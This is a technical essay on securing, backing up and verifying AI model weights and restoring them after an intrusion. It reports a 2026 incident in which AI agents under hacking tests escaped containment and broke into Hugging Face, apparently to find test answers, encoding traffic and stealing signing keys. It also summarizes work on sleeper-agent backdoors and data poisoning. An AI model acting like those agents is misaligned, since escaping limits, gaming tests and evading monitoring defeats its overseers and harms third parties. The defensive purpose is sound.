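A simple model illustrates the risks and benefits of each extra copy. Suppose a developer has n readable copies of its weights. Over a year, each copy leaks with probability p and is destroyed with probability q by something that affects only that copy, such as a failed disk. There is also a probability c that someone uses a single credential to destroy all the copies.

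leak risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

loss risk = c + (1 − c) × q^n

The weights leak if any one copy leaks. The developer loses them only if someone misuses the shared credential or every copy fails separately. The table uses illustrative values of p = 1%, q = 5% and c = 2%, because nobody has published real rates for AI developers.

| Readable copies | Leak risk | Loss risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 6.9% |
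| 2 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% |

The second copy reduces the loss risk by 4.7 percentage points and adds 1 point of leak risk, so it is worth having unless a leak would be more than 4.7 times as harmful as a loss. The third copy adds another point of leak risk but reduces the loss risk by only 0.2 points, so it is worth having only if a leak would be less than about a quarter as harmful as a loss.

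A company whose model is no better than free ones might reasonably keep three readable copies of the weights. If a model could help criminals cause mass harm, a leak might be hundreds of times worse than the cost of retraining, so even a second readable copy would be hard to justify.

Adding copies cannot bring the loss risk below 2%, because anyone with the shared credential can destroy all of them. If the developer reduced c from 2% to 0.2% by separating control of the copies, the loss risk with two copies would fall from 2.2% to about 0.45%, with no increase in leak risk. Adding a third copy would reduce the loss risk far less.

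### What the model leaves out

The leak formula assumes that copies leak independently, but one stolen password may give access to several of them, and a thief who already has the weights gains nothing from a second copy. In such cases the formula overstates the danger of extra copies.

The loss formula assumes that copies fail independently, apart from the shared credential. Two copies in the same building could burn in the same fire, so the formula would overstate the protection they give. However, a developer that notices a failed copy can replace it within days, which makes a total loss less likely than calculated. This works only if someone checks the copies, since a backup that nobody opens could have failed months ago.

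The model also treats all copies as equally secure, but RAND warns about copies that are less secure than the original. If the original has a 1% chance of leaking and a neglected backup has a 5% chance, the total leak risk is almost 6%, and most of it comes from the backup.

The risks of a leak and a loss are also correlated. Storm-0501 copied its victim's data and then deleted it, so multiplying the two probabilities would badly underestimate the chance of suffering both.

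### Two losses without an attacker

On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, destroyed G-Drive, an online storage system for civil servants' work files. It held 858 terabytes and had no outside backup. Officials told the Korean press that it was too large to back up, though 48 modern tape cartridges, at 18 terabytes each, would have held everything. Keeping the tapes up to date while more than 100,000 people edited their files would have been harder, but even a month-old copy would have saved most of the data.

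The government had told its staff to save their work on G-Drive rather than on their own computers, and agencies that relied less on G-Drive lost less in the fire. SL2 has the same storage rule for weights, which makes theft harder but also removes stray copies that might survive a disaster.

In December 2021, a script meant to delete old log files from Kyoto University's backup system deleted about 34 million research files, or 77 terabytes. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the university's supercomputer, had replaced the script with an updated version while the old one was still running. The computer continued from partway through the new version without the setting that specified which folder to clean. Fourteen research groups lost files, and four could not restore theirs from backup. The company accepted full responsibility.

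The script deleted files that nobody had changed for more than about ten days. Old checkpoints fit that description because developers save them once and never edit them. Backup software must be able to read the originals but does not need to delete them, so developers should give it read-only access to them.

### Encrypting the backups

A thief who steals an encrypted backup also needs the key to read it. Suppose a developer keeps one readable copy and two encrypted ones, and each copy and the key independently have a 1% chance of leaking. The chance that the weights leak in readable form is then about 1.02%, compared with about 3% for three readable copies. The off-site copy that the 3-2-1 rule requires therefore adds very little leak risk if it is encrypted and the key is stored somewhere else.

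Losing an encryption key makes every copy that depends on it unreadable. If the developer encrypts all three copies with one key and has a 1% chance of losing that key in a year, the risk of losing the weights rises from 2% to 3%, which is worse than with two readable copies. An intruder can also destroy a key deliberately, as the Storm-0501 attack showed.

A key is much easier to look after than a checkpoint. It is typically 32 bytes long, so the developer can print it as 64 characters and lock the paper in a safe. But each extra copy of the key makes it easier to steal as well as harder to lose, which is the same problem the developer had with copying the weights.

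The training machines also need to encrypt new checkpoints without being able to read old backups. The developer can use the same hybrid scheme as ransomware. The machines encrypt each checkpoint with a new symmetric key, then encrypt that key with a public key whose private key is kept offline. An intruder on those machines could still steal the current weights from memory, but could not decrypt any backup.

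An intruder could exploit this scheme by replacing the public key with their own, and only the intruder could then read later backups. The files would look normal until the developer tried to restore one, so engineers need to test a recent backup regularly on a separate machine.

### Splitting the key among several people

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a key into shares so that a chosen number of them can rebuild it. In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of three people can recover the key, and one person alone learns nothing about it.

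The method relies on the fact that two points define a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7.

1. The developer picks a random slope, such as 5, and draws a line that starts at 7 and rises by 5 at each step.
2. The line's height is 12 after one step, 17 after two and 22 after three. Each person receives one of these heights and the number of steps.
3. To recover the key, the first two people compare their shares. The line rises from 12 to 17, so its slope is 5, and going back one step from 12 gives 7.

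Someone who has only the 12 cannot work out where the line starts, because each possible slope gives a different starting point. Real systems use much larger numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so a single share reveals nothing about the starting point.

The next table assumes that in a given year each person has a 5% chance of losing what they hold and a 1% chance of having it stolen, independently of the others.

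| Arrangement | Chance of a thief getting the key | Chance of losing the key |
|---|---|---|
| One person has the key | 1% | 5% |
| Three people each have the whole key | 3% | 0.01% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| Three shares, all needed | 0.0001% | 14% |

The 2-of-3 scheme protects the key against both disclosure and loss better than a single keyholder does. Requiring all three shares gives the most secrecy but also the highest risk of loss, because one missing share makes the key unrecoverable. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a professional body for cryptographers, had to abandon the count in its leadership election because one of three trustees had lost his share of the key and the voting system needed all three. It reran the election with a threshold of two.

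Splitting the key creates new risks from the people who hold the shares. Two of them can work together to steal the weights, just as the Akhter twins could have approved each other's deletions at Opexus. Two can also withhold their shares and demand a ransom from the company. If all three travel on the same plane, or save their shares in the same password manager, the figures in the table no longer apply. The complete key also has to exist briefly on the machine that restores the backup, where an intruder could steal it.

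The developer should split the encryption key rather than store readable pieces of the model in different places. RAND warns that a thief might get dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of the weights of some models.

### Separate administrators

The shared credential in the model is often an administrator's account. A developer can reduce c by giving one team control of the training storage and another team control of the backups, so that nobody can delete both. Thiergart and colleagues recommend a related rule for SL5, under which two authorised people must approve any sensitive operation on protected weights.

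The two teams also need separate login systems. If the same help desk can reset both teams' passwords, or both accounts depend on one company directory, an intruder who compromises the help desk or the directory can still reach everything. Maersk's domain controllers failed together for a similar reason.

A second team also adds people who could leak the weights. Encryption largely solves this, because the backup team can store and protect files that it cannot read. But recovery is slower, because the backup team has to find the files, the keyholders have to provide their shares of the key, and the training team has to load the checkpoint. The developer should rehearse the recovery before an attack, including what happens if one of the teams is unavailable.

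### Egress limits slow backups as well as thieves

An off-site backup has to leave the protected network, so an egress limit slows it down too. At 10 megabytes a second, copying the 0.81 terabytes of Llama 3 405B's weights takes 22.5 hours. Copying a complete checkpoint of 5.7 terabytes takes more than six and a half days, and by then the training run has moved far past that checkpoint.

The limit slows the developer more than the thief. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief would compress each weight to 4 bits, since models still work fairly well at that precision. The thief would then need to move only about 203 gigabytes, which takes less than six hours at the same speed. The complete checkpoint is 28 times as large, so a limit strict enough to delay the thief for 100 days would delay the full backup for more than seven years.

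SL4 systems can send out only about 5% of the weights' size in a year, so sending even the weights alone to a backup would take about 20 years. SL5's cap of 50 gigabytes a month is looser for any model under 12 terabytes, but the SL4 cap still applies at SL5. Some experts RAND interviewed thought such limits were extremely useful and barely affected legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. The limits clearly do disrupt backups, which are legitimate work.

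Encrypted data looks random whoever encrypted it, so if a developer exempted encrypted backups from the egress limit, a thief could encrypt the weights with another key and send them out as a backup. A safer exemption would use a dedicated device that encrypts everything itself with the developer's public key and can send data only to the backup site. The device would be an obvious target, and a flaw in it could defeat the egress limit completely.

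### Offline media

Backups on physical media can be kept off the network. An 18-terabyte tape can hold three complete Llama checkpoints, and a drive that writes 400 megabytes a second can save one in about four hours. Once someone takes the tape out and puts it on a shelf, an attacker cannot use a stolen password to erase it.

The copy starts to go out of date immediately. If the developer makes a tape once a week, it could lose up to a week of training in an attack, worth $5.5 million for Llama and $67 million for a cluster of 200,000 GPUs by the earlier estimates. Daily tapes would reduce those losses to about $800,000 and $10 million. The developer should also rotate at least two sets of tapes, because an intruder can damage a tape while it is in the drive.

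Tapes and disks are easy to carry away. RAND cites a Heathrow Airport employee who in 2017 dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street that held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. It also cites a stolen laptop with personal data on 17.5 million US veterans and serving personnel. A missing backup tape might go unnoticed until the next inventory. Encryption makes the theft much less serious, but the developer then has to protect both the key and the tape for as long as the model is worth stealing.

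### Keeping the data and code instead

A developer that considers any backup of the weights too dangerous could back up only the materials for retraining. Llama's training text came to more than 15 trillion tokens. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 60 terabytes, which fits on four tapes. Stolen weights can be used immediately, but a thief who stole these tapes would need thousands of GPUs and several months to produce a model.

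Repeating the Llama training run to replace lost weights would cost about $62 million in computing and take at least 78 days. Backup tapes of the training code and dataset would be valuable to a well-funded rival, because the code contains the training methods and the dataset shows which text the developer chose.

Backing up a checkpoint from halfway through training, instead of the final weights, would save half the cost of retraining but may leave most of the leak risk. Although a thief would get a less capable model, models improve more slowly as training goes on, so the half-trained model may be nearly as dangerous as the finished one.

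Data and code are still worth backing up alongside the weights. They protect against failures that backups of the weights don't, such as losing the key to every checkpoint or discovering that someone tampered with the model early in training.

### Deleting weights in an emergency

A developer may sometimes want to destroy a copy quickly to stop an intruder from taking it. Immutable storage without an override prevents this.

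A developer can lock an encrypted backup against deletion for a year and still make it permanently unreadable by destroying the key, which it keeps in storage it controls. If the key is split into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, the developer has to destroy at least two. That takes longer when the people who hold them are in different cities.

Any method that deletes weights quickly is also useful to an attacker who wants to destroy them. An intruder could trigger the deletion directly, or fake a theft convincingly enough that the developer deletes the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that AI chips could erase sensitive data when they detect physical tampering. That would be sensible for the chip's own memory, where erasure would lose only the work since the last checkpoint, but the same mechanism on the only backup would let anyone with physical access to it destroy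 the model.

In most break-ins, disconnecting the storage is a better first step than deleting the weights because the developer can reverse it. Deletion is also pointless once the thief has a complete copy, and it could leave the thief with the only one.

Emergency deletion is easiest to justify during a physical attack, when the developer can no longer control who touches the machines. RAND notes that soldiers broke into data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. Engineers in that position might have only minutes to decide. If the building held the only copy of the weights, they would have to choose between losing the model and letting the attackers take it, and deleting it on a false alarm could waste the whole training run. With an encrypted copy in another country, they could erase the local weights immediately and restore them later.

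## Checking a restored checkpoint and its code

A backup that survives a destructive attack may still be unsafe to restore. The intruder may have altered the checkpoint, or altered the training data or code before the training job saved the checkpoint. A recovery team has to date the intrusion, choose a checkpoint, check it and rebuild the code before resuming training.

Suppose that on 20 June an intruder deletes every checkpoint on the training storage of a run the size of Llama 3 405B. Daily backups survive. The earliest sign of the intruder in the logs is a login on 12 June.

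### Dating the intrusion

The team needs to know when the intruder first became able to change the checkpoints, data or code. That may be days after the first login, and the date may differ between systems.

Hugging Face had to reconstruct such a timeline in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's summary, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's later clarification that the agents were inside its systems for only about two and a half of those days. OpenAI's technical report describes earlier activity at OpenAI, where agents misused an internal package server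 in May, two months before other agents escaped through it.

An intrusion may have begun before its first trace in the logs. The agent that broke into Hugging Face encoded its traffic, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered after decoding the traffic. Logs can also make an attack look worse than it was. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face engineer saying that the agent sent every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which simulates the action without carrying it out.

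Hugging Face used AI to read the logs and finished in hours work that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

In the example, the 11 June backup is the newest from before the first known login. An older backup would be safer if the logs are incomplete, but each day further back costs about $790,000 in repeated training, so the team wants the newest checkpoint it can trust.

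### Hashes and hash trees

A cryptographic hash is a short value that software calculates from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 32 bytes for a file of any size. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. If the team recorded a checkpoint's hash when the training job saved it, it can calculate the restored checkpoint's hash and compare the two.

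A large checkpoint consists of many files, called shards. If each of the 16,384 GPUs in the Llama run saved one, a single hash of the whole checkpoint would reveal a change but not which shard to replace. A hash tree solves this. With four shards, it works as follows:

1. The software hashes each shard.
2. It joins the first two hashes and hashes the result, then does the same with the other two.
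3. It joins the two new hashes and hashes them once more. The result is the root.

A change to any shard changes the root. To find the damaged shard, the team compares the tree with the recorded one from the root down, following whichever branch differs. A tree over 16,384 shards has 14 levels below the root, so finding one bad shard takes 14 steps. The team can also check a single shard as soon as it comes off a backup tape, using the root and 14 other hashes, which total less than 500 bytes.

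Calculating the hashes is quick. If one processor core can hash a gigabyte a second, it needs about 95 minutes for the full 5.7 terabytes, and many servers can share the work.

### How the OpenSSF project signs a model

An intruder who can edit the list of hashes can change a checkpoint, calculate its new hash and update the list, so a matching hash alone does not show that the checkpoint is unaltered. If the developer digitally signs the list with a private key, anyone with the matching public key can detect whether the list has changed since.

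OpenSSF, a foundation that works on the security of open-source software, runs a project that provides software for signing models of any format or size. The signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file with its hash, and one signature that covers the whole manifest. According to the software's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*, verification first checks the signature, then recalculates the files' hashes and compares them with the signed ones.

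The developer can sign with an ordinary key, a certificate or Sigstore, a free signing service that removes the need to guard a long-lived private key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training job proves its identity with a token from a login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public list that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

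Sigstore's log also shows when a checkpoint was signed. Without such a record, an intruder who steals an ordinary signing key on 14 June can sign an altered checkpoint and claim that the signature dates from 10 June.

### Where to keep the manifest and the key

The project stores the signature in a separate file, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* says can sit alongside the model. Keeping them together is convenient for people who download the model, but an intruder who deletes the folder also deletes the signature. The developer should send a second copy of each manifest to locked storage that the training cluster's administrators cannot change. For 16,384 shards, the hashes take about half a megabyte.

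The private signing key should never be on the training machines. A separate signing service can hold it and sign the list of hashes sent by the training job. The service should refuse to sign a second list for the same run and training step, since an intruder who controls the training job could otherwise get an altered checkpoint signed. The team also needs its own offline copy of the public key, or an intruder could replace both the signature and the key used to check it.

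Sigstore removes the long-lived key but relies more on the login system. At Hugging Face, the agents stole a key that signed identity tokens and used it to make valid tokens of their own, according to noze. If an intruder stole the equivalent key from a login system that Sigstore trusted, they could sign as the training job. The false signature would still appear in the log, but someone would have to notice that it matched no real checkpoint.

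A developer may not want a public record of when it saves checkpoints of a secret model. OpenSSF says its format also works with private Sigstore systems. A private log protects against the intruder only if it runs outside the network they broke into.

### What a match proves

If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the file is the same as the one the developer signed. This does not show that the signed version was sound, because the training job will sign a checkpoint even if it is already damaged or backdoored. The team also has to check whether the checkpoint was signed before the intrusion.

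| Result | Signed before the intruder had access | Signed while the intruder had access |
|---|---|---|
| The file matches | The intruder has not changed it | Nobody has changed it since signing, but the intruder may have influenced it earlier |
| The file does not match | Someone changed it or the storage failed, so the team needs another copy | The same, and the other copies need further checks |

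A valid signature also does not prove that the team has the right file. An intruder could replace the checkpoint from 11 June with one from 1 June and its genuine signature, and the signature would still verify. The manifest should include the run name and training step, and the team should compare them with its own records.

For the 11 June backup, a match is strong evidence if the team has dated the intrusion correctly. The remaining checks matter most if the team wants to use a later backup or if no earlier one survived.

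### Replaying a stretch of training

Suppose the team wants to use the backup from 14 June. It can start from the trusted checkpoint of 11 June, repeat the training with the same code and data in the same order, and compare the result with the stored file. A match would show that nobody had edited the weights in between. But repeating all three days takes as much computation as discarding the backup and retraining from 11 June, and the team could then keep the new checkpoint instead.

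Replaying is cheaper as a spot check. In this example the attack destroyed the five-minute checkpoints from those three days, so the shortest stretch that can be replayed is a whole day. If they had survived, each of the 864 stretches between them would cost less than $3,000 to replay. But an edit made at one moment would affect only one stretch, and replaying 86 at random would cost about $235,000 and have only a 10% chance of finding it. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) suggests starting with the stretches in which the weights changed most. That would catch a crude edit but could miss one that an intruder spread over many small steps.

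Replaying the training may not reproduce a checkpoint exactly, even if nobody has tampered with it. GPUs round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, for example, adding 1,000, 4 and 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 is rounded down at each step. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A training job splits its sums among thousands of processors, which may combine them in a different order each time, and the small differences grow as training continues. The team therefore has to accept some difference between the replayed checkpoint and the restored one, and an intruder's edit could be small enough to fall within it.

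Developers can make training repeatable, though this usually slows it down. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced training exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU by calculating at higher precision than the model needed and recording how borderline numbers were rounded. Their largest model had 117 million weights, and Llama 3 405B has about 3,500 times as many.

Replaying also fails to detect altered data, because training on the same altered data again gives the same result. *Trainwreck* (Zahálka, 2023) demonstrates such an attack on image classifiers. The attacker replaces training images with almost invisibly altered copies. The number of images in each category stays the same, so counting them doesn't reveal the attack. The attacker can also choose how many images to alter, so that the model gets only somewhat worse and its engineers blame their own mistakes.

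Zahálka recommends keeping extra copies of the data and comparing hashes. His experiments used small images, but hashing works for any file. OpenSSF's project focuses on models, and Sigstore describes datasets as a future extension, so a developer may need to make its own signed manifest for the training data.

### Repeating old evaluations

Developers usually test checkpoints during training. If they stored the results outside the intruder's reach, they can run the same tests on the restored checkpoint. The same weights should give nearly the same answers, so a clear difference suggests that the file has changed since the first test. This check is useful when a manifest is missing, but it is much weaker than comparing hashes.

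Stored answers are more useful than stored scores for detecting changes to a model. On a test of 1,000 questions, an altered model could get 20 wrong that the original got right, and 20 right that the original got wrong. Its score would stay the same, but comparing the answers would show 40 differences. The developer can also save the probability that the model gave to each possible next word on a fixed set of questions, which would reveal smaller changes.

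These comparisons show whether the checkpoint has changed since it was first tested. To judge whether it was sound then, the team has to compare it with earlier checkpoints. A sudden drop in scores on one subject would be suspicious, but scores can also fall during ordinary training.

### Searching for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Standard tests are unlikely to include the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can pass them all.

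An intruder may need to change very little training data to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents could make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights. This was a simple backdoor, and a more harmful one might need more documents.

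Later training may not remove a backdoor. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 but inserted security flaws when told it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training. Anthropic researchers later found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could detect almost every case where such a model was about to misbehave. The test works only when the trigger is present, so it is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to searching a restored checkpoint.

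Microsoft researchers published a more suitable tool in February 2026. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the tool gets the model to reproduce parts of those examples, then looks for phrases that behave like triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights, about a 29th the size of Llama 3 405B. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and could miss a backdoor that inserts varied flaws into code.

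Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test of a model's answers will find. For some simple kinds of model, even someone who can inspect all the weights cannot detect it. An intruder with a few days' access may not be able to plant such a backdoor, but the result means that a search that finds nothing can never prove that a model is clean.

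A recovery team has some advantages over someone examining an unfamiliar model because it may have the training data and an earlier checkpoint for comparison. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only ask the model questions failed. All four teams knew there was something to find, whereas a recovery team would not.

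If a trusted checkpoint from before the intrusion exists, restoring it is better than relying on a search for backdoors in a later one. In the example, using the 11 June backup instead of the 14 June one costs about $2.4 million, which is little compared with releasing a model that may have a backdoor.

### Files that run code when opened

Loading some model files can run code. Older PyTorch checkpoints use a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call other functions, so an intruder could hide malware in a backup and regain access when the team loads it on the rebuilt cluster. The team should check the hashes before loading any files, because calculating a hash reads a file without following its instructions.

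Datasets can carry the same risk. The intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's systems processed it.

The SafeTensors format avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how they are arranged. But a developer that keeps its weights in SafeTensors may still save the optimizer state in a PyTorch file. Since January 2025, PyTorch has by default blocked most functions from running when it loads a file. Earlier versions offered the same protection as an option, but a flaw let a malicious file run code anyway. The flaw is a particular danger during recovery because a team may reinstall an old version to reproduce the original run exactly.

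If the team has to use a file it does not trust, it can open the file on an isolated machine and copy the weights into a new SafeTensors file. This leaves any malware behind, but a backdoor in the weights would remain.

### Rebuilding the code

A clean checkpoint is of little use if the code that resumes training still contains the intruder's changes. Most developers keep their code in Git, which records each set of changes as a commit. Each commit contains a hash of the files and the hash of the commit before it, so changing an old commit changes the hash of every later one. If the latest trusted commit has the same hash on the server as on a laptop that was offline during the attack, the whole history up to that commit is the same on both.

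The hashes do not show who made a change. Engineers can sign their commits, but an intruder who controls an engineer's laptop may be able to sign as well. Intruders can also take over automated accounts. noze reports that the agents at Hugging Face took over an application with permission to change the company's code on GitHub. GitHub can sign such an application's commits and mark them as verified, but this confirms only that they came from the application. The team should read every change made after the suspected start of the intrusion, whoever signed it.

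A developer must also check the programs built from its code. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added a back door while the company was building its software. The stored source code looked clean, and the company signed the infected product. Reproducible builds can expose this kind of attack, because two separate machines that build the same source code should produce identical files. Many builds fail this test for harmless reasons, such as including the time of the build, so developers need to remove those differences before an attack. A team without reproducible builds should discard the old programs and build new ones from reviewed code on a clean machine.

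A provenance record is a signed statement of which code and build system produced a file. The TanStack attack showed that an infected package can still have a valid record. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, says the Cloud Security Alliance considers that attack the first documented bypass of Build Level 3 in SLSA, a widely used standard for such records. A recovery team should therefore trust only records from before the intruder could reach the build system.

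Similar records can cover training. In *AIBoMGen*, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype platform that hashes the datasets, the finished model and its test results, then signs a record linking them. In their tests, it reliably detected changes to these files and hardly slowed training. But users can run only approved training programs, because anyone who could run their own code on the training machines might falsify the record. Frontier researchers would find this restriction hard to accept because they change their training code constantly.

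### How Hugging Face checked its models

The agents destroyed nothing, so Hugging Face did not have to restore any models. It still had to find out whether the agents had altered the models and datasets that other people download.

Hugging Face's strongest evidence concerns its own software. On 16 July, the company said it had "verified clean" its published packages and its container images, which are packaged programs ready to run. Its technical report of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), explains the attack in more detail. According to noze's account of the report, the images and packages matched their expected hashes. The agents had been able to change source code, but a review found no unauthorized commits, branches or automated build instructions.

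For public models and datasets, the July disclosure makes the weaker claim that the company found no evidence of tampering. It does not explain how the company checked them. The company may have relied on the reconstructed list of the agents' actions, which includes only those that investigators could recover. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* makes a similar point about the company's other findings, which apply only to the logs and machines it examined.

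Hugging Face records a SHA-256 hash for each large file it hosts, so it could check the files by recalculating every hash, although that would mean reading an enormous amount of data. It would also have to compare the results with a list of hashes that the agents could not have changed. A developer that recorded its own model's hashes before 9 July can download the model again and compare the hashes itself.

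### Resuming the run

The team in the example should load the checkpoint onto clean machines. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) credits Hugging Face's recovery partly to large-scale credential replacement and to infrastructure that engineers replace instead of repairing. The team would also need a new signing key if the intruder could have reached the old one.

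To continue as before, the training job needs the weights, the optimizer state, its position in the dataset and the state of its random-number generator. The team has to repeat the nine days of training from 11 to 20 June anyway, so it can use them to check the original run. If the original logs survive, engineers can compare the model's error at each step with the error recorded the first time, and the two curves should stay close. If they separate at the step the original run reached on 13 June, the intruder may have altered the original run that day, or the rebuilt code or data may differ from the originals. The team should pause and find out which before it signs any new checkpoints.
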